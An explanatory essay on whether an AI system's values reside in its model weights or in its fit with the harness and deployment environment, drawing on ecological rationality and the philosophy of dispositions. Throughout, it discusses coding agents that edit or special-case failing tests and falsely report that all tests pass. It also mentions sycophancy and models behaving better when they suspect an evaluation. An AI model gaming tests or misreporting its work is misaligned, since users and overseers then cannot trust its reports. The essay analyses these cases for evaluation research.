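# Are an AI system's values in the model or in its fit with the environment?

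## What it means to ask where an AI system's values are

People who test AI systems often describe a system as honest or biased, as though it had a character. Most such systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Companies build these models into products that write software or answer customers. Asking where an AI system's values are means asking whether a word like "honest" describes the model alone or the model together with the setting in which people use it.

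A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Suppose a programmer asks one to repair a function, and after several attempts the function still fails a unit test, a short piece of code that runs the function and compares its answer with the expected one. The agent can report the failure, or it can open the test file, change the expected answer and announce that all tests pass. Agents do behave this way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit cheating on tests by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

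Suppose two products run the same model. In the tests-must-pass product, the agent's instructions are to make every test pass, it has permission to change the test files, and the software sends it back to work until the tests succeed. In the may-stop product, the agent's instructions are to stop and explain when a test looks wrong, and it can use a command to hand the task to a human. The same model may edit the test in the first product and report the failure in the second, which raises the question of whether the model is honest.

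### Weights, harness and deployment environment

The two products share the same weights, which are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds to any given input (apart from the random draw most systems use to choose each next word). *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes how training produces these weights. The first stage, training on text, leaves the model with no particular goal except perhaps predicting what comes next. Developers then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples to some set of high-level values, which the developers hope are the ones they intended.

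The products differ mostly in their harness, the software around the model. It includes the system prompt (instructions that the product's maker puts before anything the user types), the memory, the tools and the loop that lets the model act, see the result and act again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the layer that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools the model works from. Here "harness" covers both.

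The deployment environment is wider still and includes everything outside the weights that shapes behaviour in use: the harness, the task, the users, other agents, oversight and consequences. For the coding agent, it includes whether the test was wrong from the start and whether a colleague will review the changes. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour B is a function of the weights M, the scaffolding S and the context C, which covers the users, the kind of task and the oversight. S and C together make up the deployment environment.

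### How evaluators infer values

Some evaluators give models questionnaires written for people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) queried each of 106 language models 150,000 times across 625 scenarios. They then placed the models' answers and those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten scales, which include power and tradition.

Other evaluators use forced choices, in which the model must repeatedly pick between two described outcomes, and compute a ranking from its picks. A coding agent might have to choose between delivering a working program late and delivering one on time that only passes its tests. The method is convenient, but it treats values as preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values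 and use preferences in their place, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices.

A third source of evidence is what agents do. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterward. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the coding case, the transcript ends with "all tests pass" and the outcome includes an altered test file. Zhong and colleagues make such records easier to interpret by changing a test so that it contradicts the written specification. They tell the agent that the specification takes priority, so it can pass the test only by disobeying that instruction.

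Even when it is clear what a system did, observers can disagree about which value its choice shows. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a test about booking a flight. The model failed the test as written, although Anthropic thought its solution was better for the customer. One observer could attribute to the model a taste for loopholes, and another a concern for the customer. An apparent value is a priority that an observer attributes to a system based on its choices. The term leaves open what inside or outside the model produced those choices.

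### Four meanings of "in the model"

Someone who says that the coding agent's honesty, or its lack of honesty, is in the model may mean any of four things:

1. Storage: the weights hold the value.
2. Stability: the value stays the same when the environment changes.
3. Variation: differences between models explain more of the variation in behaviour than differences between environments do.
4. Leverage: changing the weights is the effective way to change the behaviour.

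Hardly anyone would dispute that an agent's values are stored in its weights in the weak sense that every response it gives passes through them. In the stronger sense, the weights contain something specific, such as a priority on truthful reporting, that affects many different decisions. Even then, the agent may not behave the same way in every environment. The weights might contain the rule "edit the test if the work cannot otherwise end; if it can, report the failure". Although the whole rule is in the weights, the agent's honesty would depend on whether the product lets it end the work without editing the test.

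An agent can also behave consistently without having the corresponding value stored in its weights. If every product on the market locked its test files and blocked every other way of faking a pass, the agent would report its failures in all of them, even when an evaluator varied the programming language and the wording of the request. These restrictions would explain the consistency, and the weights might contain no leaning towards honesty.

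How much of the variation comes from models and how much from environments is a statistical question, and the answer depends on which ones the evaluator compares. *How good is your harness?*, a 2026 conference paper, takes this statistical approach and presents a method for attributing the variation in agents' scores to their models and their harnesses. The following invented figures give the share of failing tasks in which an agent edits the test.

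| | May-stop product | May-stop product with vaguer instructions | Tests-must-pass product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Model Y | 40% | 50% | 90% |

An evaluator who tries only the two may-stop products finds the models 30 points apart and the products 10 points apart. Measured by squared distances from the average, as is standard in statistics, the choice of model accounts for 90% of the variation. If the evaluator instead compares the original may-stop product with the tests-must-pass product, the models are still 30 points apart but the products are 50 points apart, so the models' share drops to about 26% even though their weights haven't changed. For simplicity, each product in the table shifts both models' rates by the same amount. If the tests-must-pass product raised model X's rate by 50 points and left model Y's unchanged, the effect of the environment would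 depend on the model. This is called an interaction, and it would mean that the effects of model and product could no longer simply be added.

The point of leverage, where a developer can best change an agent's behaviour, can also differ from the source of that behaviour. Suppose the weights hold a strong priority on passing tests. Locking the test files takes little effort and stops the agent from editing them, but it leaves the priority unchanged. The agent may then write a function that recognises the test's exact input and returns the expected answer, which Zhong and colleagues call special casing. Conversely, a careless line in a system prompt may cause the agent to edit the tests, and a developer may still prefer to retrain the model so that it reports failures whatever the prompt.

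Writers who don't distinguish these meanings can seem to contradict each other when they hardly disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends largely on context, chiefly because a model often cannot see what would make a request harmful. For example, a fraudulent email reads like any other email, and the harm lies in the web page it links to. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends its title as meaning that safety interventions at the level of the model sometimes make sense, which is a claim about leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this too, since they say that aligning models is not useless.

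### Two simple answers and an intermediate one

The view that an AI system's values are in the weights combines two claims, that the model stores its values and that they are stable. Zhang and colleagues include stability in their definition of a language model's values, which they describe as a "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgments reflect across diverse contexts. The environment still affects how those values are expressed. Zhang and colleagues model each answer as the joint result of a prior (inherent dispositions, such as those in the weights), an environment (such as the user's prompt) and cognition (the model's reasoning before it answers). On this view, the agent that edits tests had a weak regard for honesty all along, but nothing in the may-stop product revealed it.

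The answer "in the fit" treats a value word such as "honest" as a description of a system and its environment together. It draws on ecological rationality, the view that how good a decision rule is depends on the environment where it is used. Suppose that the weights hold nothing more specific than a rule to keep working until the checks succeed. The rule leads to working programs and true reports when the tests are sound and the agent can't edit them, but to a falsified result when a test is faulty and the agent can edit it. An observer would call the agent honest in the first setting and dishonest in the second, though the rule is the same in both.

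According to the intermediate answer, the weights store a pattern of responses to situations. Such a pattern is an if-then profile: what an agent does in each kind of situation, treated as a stable property of the agent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contains a formal version. It represents an agent partly by a function

μ : Π → Δ(V)

where Π is the set of admissible prompts, V is the set of possible valuations (ways of ranking outcomes) and Δ(V) is the set of probability distributions over them. Give the function a prompt, and it returns the probability of each ranking. The instructions of the tests-must-pass product might yield a distribution in which most of the probability lies on rankings that put a passed test above a true report, and those of the may-stop product might yield the reverse. The function μ is the same throughout. To describe a whole deployment environment, Π would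 have to include files, tools and users as well as prompts.

All three answers are compatible with what the agent did in the two products. They differ over what stays the same across the products: a ranking of priorities, a rule that is neither honest nor dishonest by itself, or the entire mapping from situations to rankings.

### What depends on the answer

The answer affects what we can conclude from a test. If honesty is a stable property of the weights, a test in one harness is informative about every product that runs them. If it belongs to the pairing of model and harness, the result covers only the tested pairing and others that closely resemble it. On the intermediate view, the evaluator has learned how the model behaves in one of many environments. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imagined medical products that have the same weights. One passes a doctor's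 question about a drug interaction straight to the model, and the other requires the model to ask first about the patient's history, medication and allergies. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish the two products, so they want anyone who makes a claim about a system's alignment to state the level at which the evidence was collected, from the bare model up to the deployed system.

Companies already sell one set of weights as more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes their successors the same way. Fable, the version for general use, has extra classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on risky subjects. At the launch of Fable 5, when a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request went to an older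 model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the caution users attributed to Fable therefore came from a different set of weights. Anthropic chose which configuration to use for each test and noted its choice.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the weights are only part of the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make accountability simple, with a company liable only when its model's guarantees failed. *How to Count AIs* traces an agent's goals to six sources. Three are part of training, which the developer controls. The other three are the system prompt, the user's prompt and the environment, which three other parties may control. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, and its maker, xAI, blamed a faulty system prompt rather than the underlying model (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company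 xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, 2025). xAI was answerable for both the prompt and the model, so the blame stayed with the company, but it might have shifted if another firm had written the prompt.

The answer also affects what to repair. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write briefly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the weights were unaffected, and Anthropic made its repairs in the harness. These faults concerned competence more than values, but someone who saw only the behaviour could easily have blamed the model.

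OpenAI had the opposite case a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts the probable cause in training, where a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company first changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly, then restored the earlier version of the model. Anthropic also started with the system prompt when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 became worse in some respects at responding to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem in the system prompt of its own chat service and left the correction in training to future releases. This kind of fix reaches only products that use the prompt, so a firm that runs the same weights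 under its own instructions has to find and fix the problem itself.

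## Ecological rationality and the fit between a rule and its environment

The idea that a value could lie in the fit between a system and its environment comes from research on human decisions. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the decision-maker of traditional economics, who knows almost everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which action satisfies them best. Simon doubted that real people resemble this figure. In his theory of bounded rationality, agents have limited knowledge and computing power, and they often satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough. How well this works depends partly on the agent's environment. An animal that wanders about eating whatever it finds will do well where food is plentiful but starve where it is scarce. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) counts the structure of the environment,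 which Simon examined in a 1956 paper, among the most important factors in the theory.

Simon's best-known illustration is an ant walking home across a beach. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, the ant angles across a steep dunelet, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a way of dealing with each obstacle. Simon writes that the path's complexity is "really a complexity in the surface of the beach". He meant this as a testable hypothesis. An engineer could build a machine with the ant's size, senses and means of movement, give it a few rules for slopes and barriers, and see whether it behaved like the ant. Simon then proposed the same hypothesis about human thinking.

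In 1990 Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task and the other is the computational capacity of the agent, and nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade. This comparison gives the agent more weight than his example of the ant, which attributes nearly all the complexity of behaviour to the environment.

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues turned these images into a research programme on heuristics, simple rules that use little information. In *Ecological Rationality* (2012), Todd and Gigerenzer reject the assumption that more information and computation always lead to better decisions. The programme defines a way of thinking as rational to the extent that it can be expected to do well in the setting where someone uses it (Rich, *New Philosophical Underpinnings for Ecological Rationality*). Research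 therefore has to cover the structure of both environments and heuristics, and the match between them (*Human Heuristics for Autonomous Agents*, 2008).

### Take-the-best in two countries

Take-the-best is a heuristic for choosing between two options. It goes through the available cues in order of importance, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that this cue favours.

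Suppose a traveller has to guess which of two towns is larger. She knows whether each has an airport, a university and a top-division football club, and she considers the cues in that order. Town A has only the airport. Town B has the university and the club. If she follows the take-the-best rule, she picks town A because it has an airport and town B doesn't, and she ignores the other two cues.

Whether she is right depends on how strongly each cue is related to a town's size. In two invented countries, each cue is worth a number of points, and the town with the higher total is larger. In the first country, the airport is worth 4 points, the university 2 and the club 1. In the second, they are worth 3, 2 and 2.

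| | Airport | University | Club | Total in the first country | Total in the second country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Town B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first country, town A is larger, and take-the-best gives the same answer as adding everything up. In the second, town B is larger, and take-the-best is wrong. The traveller followed the same rule and knew the same facts about the towns both times.

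Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out the general condition. Let the cues have weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ in order of importance. Take-the-best agrees with the full sum for every possible pair of options if each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones:

wₖ > wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂ + … + wₙ for every k < n

To prove this, suppose cue k is the first on which the options differ, and it favours A. A then leads by wₖ. At worst, every later cue favours B, so B gains back wₖ₊₁ + … + wₙ. If the condition holds, that is less than wₖ and A stays ahead. In the first country, 4 exceeds 2 + 1 and 2 exceeds 1, so take-the-best never picks the wrong option. In the second, 3 is less than 2 + 2, so the condition fails. Psychologists call weights that meet the condition noncompensatory, because the less important cues, even combined, cannot compensate for a more important one.

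The rule can still be useful when the condition is broken. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight kinds of town, which form 28 pairs of different kinds. With the second country's weights, take-the-best chooses wrongly in only one of these pairs, the one in the table, and in two others the totals are equal. A traveller would hardly ever be wrong if that one pair were rare, but always wrong if it were the only pair they met. The environment therefore affects the rule's success through both what the cues are worth and which choices come up.

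Tallying is a rival heuristic that counts the cues in favour of each option and ignores their weights. It picks town B in both countries, so it is right only in the country where take-the-best is wrong. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues explain in *The roots of rationality* that take-the-best suits situations in which a single cue is likely to dominate, while tallying suits those in which the cues are about equally informative. They connect this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no optimisation algorithm is best in every setting. Any assumption an algorithm relies on is misleading in some environment.

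So far the traveller's rule could at best match the full sum. In practice people have to estimate how well each cue predicts, often from a few cases, and a formula that weighs every cue may then fit chance features of those cases. Take-the-best has less to estimate, and on some real data it predicts better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that uses all the cues. When investors have many options and a short record of past returns, no optimising model has consistently beaten dividing the money equally among the options.

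Nothing guarantees that people end up with a rule that suits their surroundings. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that the process of adaptation that is supposed to match heuristics to environments would need astronomical computing resources to guarantee even minimal rationality. Researchers therefore have to show in each case that a heuristic fits its environment.

### From rationality to values

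All of this concerns how well a rule performs. Applying it to the values of an AI system takes a further argument:

1. Observers ascribe values to a system on the basis of its pattern of choices.
2. A fixed rule produces different patterns of choice in different environments.
3. Therefore, the value that observers ascribe belongs to the rule and the environment together.

Suppose a coding agent always does whatever satisfies the most automatic checks. It faces 20 unit tests, one of which is faulty, and a 21st check that compares its final report with the test log. If the test files are locked and the agent has no other way to fake a pass, its best option is to pass 19 tests and report the failure, which satisfies 20 checks. A false report would satisfy only 19. If the agent can edit the files, it can rewrite the faulty test and report that everything passes. The report then matches the log,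 so all 21 checks succeed. The same rule therefore makes the agent look honest in a product that locks the test files and dishonest in one that doesn't.

It is possible to write a condition for this agent that resembles the one for take-the-best. Let s(a) be the number of checks that action a satisfies, H the honest actions available at some choice and D the dishonest ones. The agent is certain to look honest in an environment if, at every choice it meets there,

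max s(a) over H > max s(a) over D.

In the locked product the comparison is 20 against 19, and in the open one it is 20 against 21. A condition like this gives the word "fit" some definite meaning. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper on AI and robotics, argues that nobody can tell whether a pattern of behaviour is adaptive without knowing the agent's environment. It asks for a principled account of the features that make the behaviour adaptive. Anyone who says that honesty lies in the fit needs a similar account of which features of a product matter. That account is much harder to give for a real language model than for an agent with one invented rule.

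The premise that observers ascribe values from choices describes much of what evaluators do, but people often also consider the circumstances. A shop assistant who gives correct change while the owner is watching earns little credit for honesty. Simon imagines showing a friend an unlabelled sketch of the ant's path and asking whose it is. It could belong to an expert skier, a boat sailing upwind, or a student searching for a proof. Someone who also saw the beach would judge the walker differently from someone who saw only the line. An observer who knows that the test files are locked can likewise wait to call the agent honest until it has had a chance to cheat.

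Only some fixed rules produce different patterns in different environments. An agent with the rule "report what happened" will give true reports in both products, as long as it can tell what happened. The "no free lunch" theorems do not rule out such an agent, since they concern success at solving unknown problems, and an agent can truthfully report that it has failed. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models resemble the check-maximiser or the reliable reporter.

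Take-the-best also supports this claim less than it first appears to. The traveller picks town A in both countries, so the environment changes only whether her choice is correct. The ant is a better precedent because it would walk a different path on another beach. Values can depend on the environment in either way. The check-maximiser acts differently when the files are open. An agent that ends every job with the sentence "all tests pass" does the same thing everywhere, but whether its report is true depends on the project. The fraudulent email that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss is like that report.

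Even if both premises are granted, the argument needs a third, that a word like "honest" refers to the pattern of conduct and to nothing behind it. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (2015) finds a similar gap in defences of human reasoning. A heuristic may have a good adaptive rationale without the person who uses it being a good reasoner, and the paper argues that some defenders of ecological rationality conflate the two. Similarly, a product may give true reports even though the model in it is not honest. Someone who accepts the third premise can call the agent in the locked product honest, but someone who uses "honest" to mean a concern with the truth will say that the agent cared only about checks all along and that the observer of the locked product was mistaken.

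There are precedents for ascribing a trait to more than the individual. At a workshop described in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Mirta Galesic proposed understanding intelligence as a kind of fit between a cognitive system and its environment. Relevant features of the environment could include the risk and complexity of a task, or the presence of others with whom an agent might cooperate or compete. In *Two types of ecological rationality*, Dekker and Remic (2018) distinguish Gigerenzer's use of the term from that of the economist Vernon Smith, who applies it to social institutions such as markets. A market can reach an efficient price even though no trader knows what that price should be. But intelligence and efficiency are measures of performance, which are easier to credit to a whole arrangement than caring about something is.

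An informal discussion of AI alignment on an online forum applies the idea to values, using the example of a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of programs in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator. While the two are well matched, the generator has to make good images. If someone strengthens the generator until it overpowers the discriminator, it can succeed with bad ones. Perhaps the generator only ever valued fooling the discriminator, or perhaps the pair valued good images and half of that value was in the discriminator.

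The second description sets no obvious limit on which outside pressures count as part of a system's values. If the discriminator's pressure is part of the generator's values, then the pressure of natural selection might be part of ours, and we would have to count reproductive success among the things we value, which hardly anyone accepts. A defender of the fit view could answer that only the environment in which the system currently acts is relevant, which excludes the evolutionary past. The defender could then keep the claim about the locked test files, but would still have to decide how much of the present environment to include.

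### Means and ends

Ecological rationality evaluates how well a rule serves a goal and takes the goal as given. Take-the-best is wrong in the second country only because the traveller wants to find the larger town. If she wanted the town with the airport, it would be right in both countries. Bhui and colleagues make this assumption explicit at the start of their account of individual decisions, where they suppose that there is a problem to solve and a criterion, from the agent's own perspective, for how well the agent has solved it. An argument that starts from a fixed goal can't show that the agent's goals depend on the environment.

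Simon's ant example has the same limitation. He says that another small creature might follow a similar path on the same beach if it had "a home at the same place as the ant". The beach explains the bends in the path but not the destination, which has to come from the ant. Simon also says that a person's behaviour will mostly reflect the outer environment "in the light of" the person's goals. Read this way, the example suggests that values belong to the agent and the environment shapes only how they are expressed, which is close to the view that a model's weights contain its values.

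Defenders of the extension have two replies. One is that many of the traits evaluators test for could be means to other ends. An agent may ask permission before deleting files because this usually gets the job done with fewer complaints. Its caution would then be a strategy whose success depends on how users respond, and ecological rationality would apply to it unchanged. This reply covers only values that are means to something else, and an observer can't tell from an agent's cautious behavior whether its caution is one of them.

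The other reply is that a product can supply the model's goal. An ant can't be instructed to adopt a new home, but one product's system prompt can instruct a model to maximise sales, and another's can instruct it to protect customers from unsuitable purchases. The environment then sets the goal as well as the obstacles. The weights must still supply an inclination to adopt the goals the model receives, though it may refuse some of them. That inclination could be all the two products share, and neither "greedy" nor "protective" would describe it well.

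These replies show that the fit argument can apply to some ends as well as means. They rely on facts about language models and their instructions, so research on human heuristics is not evidence for this part of the argument.

### The rule inside the agent

Another objection is that the agent keeps the same rule when its environment changes. Simon called the ant simple, but even his imagined machine needs rules for slopes and obstacles before it can go anywhere. Miłkowski stresses that the inner architecture stays the same across environments and so helps to explain behaviour in all of them. If the traveller uses tallying instead of take-the-best, the answers change in both countries. On this view, researchers should look for the constant rule and use it to describe the agent.

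Supporters of the fit view can accept all of this. They say that the rule is in the weights, but that a value word such as "honest" does not describe it. The rule "satisfy as many checks as possible" is not itself honest, just as "stop at the first cue that differs" is not itself accurate. The disagreement is then about how the value word relates to the rule. Calling an agent honest describes its rule quite well if the rule is directly about telling the truth, as "report what happened" is, but the agent's honesty depends much more on its surroundings when the rule doesn't refer to truth at all.

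The reply works best when the rule is simple, and a language model may be far from simple. Simon hypothesized that human thought is simple, but he preferred to count the large amount of information people store in memory as part of the environment to which they adapt. The title of a later chapter in his *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996) includes the phrase "Memory as Environment for Thought". He had already written in 1955 that an agent's state of information could count as a feature of either the agent or its environment.

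Most of what a language model knows is in its weights, along with whatever inclines it towards some answers rather than others. If stored knowledge belongs to the environment, then large parts of the weights do too, and a value could be "in the environment" while still being inside the model. *Lifeworld Analysis* argues that Simon and Allen Newell's theory of problem solving blurs the difference between agent and environment. For someone deciding whether to retrain a model or rewrite its system prompt, it is more useful to treat everything in the weights as part of the agent.

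Earlier environments also shaped the weights. Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, point out that behaviour depends on the current environment through the senses and on previous ones through memory. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, give an example. They used a language model to generate about 10,000 problems in which one quantity depends on another, such as weight on calories eaten. About three-quarters of these relationships were straight lines, most of them rising. They trained a neural network on the problems and then gave it new ones to learn from examples, without changing its weights. Its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. People also find rising lines easier to learn.

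Training left this network's weights with an expectation about the world that fit one environment, and the network kept that expectation in others. How accurately it predicts therefore depends on which lines come next. The experiment measured prediction errors, so it isn't direct evidence about values. It does show that a trained network can hold a stable bias of its own while its performance still depends on the match with its environment, so evidence for either is not evidence against the other.

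### What the agent can know

Another objection concerns externalism, the view that whether an agent is rational depends on facts it may not know. Suppose the traveller flies to the second country with good reason to think it resembles the first, uses take-the-best, and picks the wrong town. An externalist who judges the rule by the country she is actually in will say she used a bad rule, although she had no way of finding that out.

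The same problem arises in process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Dusi objects that the original theory classified processes as reliable or unreliable regardless of environment, even though many are reliable only in some environments. He proposes assessing reliability relative to the environment where the reasoning takes place. This makes the theory fit the psychology better, but it raises the question of whether a reasoner's beliefs are justified when she doesn't know which environment she is in.

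The philosopher David Thorstad raised that question in a 2024 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, asking how the apparent externalism of the leading approaches fits with the fact that bounded agents must judge on limited information. In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) develops an account in which rationality is relative to the environment but not externalist. He argues that it keeps many advantages of the externalist theories while avoiding key challenges to them, and he applies it to people caught in poverty traps, where being poor makes it hard to escape poverty. In the interview, he credited the philosopher Jennifer Morton with showing him that behaviour which looks irrational in poor people can be a reasonable response to a difficult situation. Someone who holds this view will try to improve the situation before blaming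 the person.

Relativity to the environment and externalism are therefore separate claims, and the argument from fit to values often needs only the first. Suppose a coding agent finds a note in the project saying that a test is obsolete, deletes the test, and reports that the remaining tests pass. If the note was correct, the agent did what a careful programmer would do. If the note was out of date, the agent removed a useful test, but few people would call it dishonest. We judge honesty largely by what a speaker had reason to believe, so we should judge the agent equally honest in two settings that look identical to it.

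The environment matters to an agent's honesty mainly through the inputs the agent receives: the prompt, the files it reads and the results its tools return. An if-then profile of the agent, which fully describes how it responds to each of these inputs, would contain most of what an observer needs to judge its honesty. Whether words such as "safe" and "harmless" apply also depends on consequences the agent may never see, as with the fraudulent email.

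## Values as dispositions, and the debate over character and situation

An if-then profile covers situations an agent may never meet, so it describes what the agent would do as well as what it has done. In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the usual example is fragility. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years is still fragile, because it would have broken if someone had struck it. If honesty is a disposition, a coding agent can have it or lack it before it meets a failing test.

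The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from a definition known as the simple conditional analysis:

An object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

For the coding agent, C might be being given a unit test that it cannot pass honestly, and M might be editing that test. If the definition were right, an evaluator could test for this disposition by setting up C and seeing whether the agent does M. Philosophers have found several kinds of case in which that method gives the wrong answer.

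### Masks, finks and mimics

A fragile glass packed in foam will probably survive being dropped. The foam leaves the glass's structure unchanged but interrupts the process by which the impact would break it. Philosophers call the foam a mask. Locked test files similarly mask an agent's tendency to edit failing tests. A clean record in one setting may therefore mean only that something in the setting blocks the behaviour.

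In other cases the test itself removes the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that the device could be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker. A harness can work in the same way. Suppose it adds the line "never edit tests" to the agent's instructions as soon as a test fails. With its original instructions, the agent is disposed to edit failing tests, but a failure triggers the new instruction, which removes that disposition. A model that behaves better because it suspects an evaluation is different, because it has one tendency for situations that look like tests and another for the rest, and it keeps both throughout.

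A disposition can also seem present when it is absent. Lewis imagined a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would break if someone struck it, yet it is not fragile. Similarly, a product can seem honest if its software discards the agent's summary and shows users the test log. Users also attributed caution to Fable 5 when an older model had answered them.

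Lewis proposed a better definition. Slightly simplified, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C held and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, such as the molecular structure of a glass. This definition handles Martin's wire, which would conduct if it kept the property that makes it live, but not the glass packed in foam, which keeps its structure and still does not break.

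Lewis answered by making C more specific, so that the glass is disposed to break when someone strikes it without packing. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use the same strategy to defend the simple definition. On their view, a glass in foam is not disposed to break when someone strikes it, only to break when someone strikes it without the foam. The two sides disagree about how to describe the packed glass but agree about what would happen to it with and without foam. An evaluator can avoid the disagreement by reporting the condition along with the behaviour, as in "edits failing tests when the files are open". The condition has to be definite, because any agent is honest "unless something interferes" if every lie it tells counts as interference.

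### Fragility and the power of a key

Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, so that two objects with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He defended this with a story about a sorcerer who resolves to make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is a duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis concluded that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and that a disposition of the sorcerer protects it. By the same reasoning, if honesty is intrinsic to a model's weights, the model is equally honest in the tests-must-pass product and the may-stop product, since both run exact copies of those weights.

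The best-known counterexample to the view that an object's dispositions depend only on the object itself is Sydney Shoemaker's key, which is disposed to open his front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock, the key loses this disposition although the key itself has not changed. One reply is that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain type, which it still has. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that this reply fails and that many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on an object's surroundings. Her examples include weight and vulnerability. A suitcase weighs less on the moon, and a town becomes less vulnerable when an ally stations troops nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts such cases. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park 2017) rejects them, partly because an object would seem to keep its dispositions in a world that contained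 nothing else.

Some words applied to AI systems work like "fragile", and others work like "able to open Shoemaker's door". An agent's tendency to report what it takes to be true resembles fragility. Locked files can hide the lack of this tendency, and a test log can make an agent seem to have it, but neither changes what the agent would say if left to itself. Harmlessness is more like the key's power to open the door, because it also depends on things outside the model. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a fraudulent email, a model that writes the same words can become harmful when someone else changes the linked web page.

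Retraining alters the model itself, much as annealing, the heat treatment glassblowers use to make a new joint less fragile, alters the glass. A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and it is harder to say whether it is part of the agent or part of the environment. Someone who thinks honesty is intrinsic to the weights will count the prompt among the conditions C, whereas someone who takes the agent to be the weights and the prompt together will say that a new prompt makes a different agent.

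Lewis gives the example of himself and a certain disc, which are disposed so that he would have a sensation of yellow if they came together. We can ascribe this disposition to Lewis, to the disc or to the pair, and ordinarily it does not matter which we choose. It does matter when the meeting would change one of the two and leave the other as it was. Similarly, if an AI product never changes, it makes no practical difference whether we call the model or its harness honest. But developers often keep the weights and replace the harness, or the reverse, and then they need to know which part the honesty depended on.

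### The debate over persons and situations

Psychologists have argued about people in similar terms for about a century. Kurt Lewin wrote that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment, B = f(P, E). *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this principle in its work on language models, and Vishwarupe and colleagues' formula for AI systems has the same form. The psychologists disagreed about how much each part contributes, and such a formula is compatible with almost any view on that.

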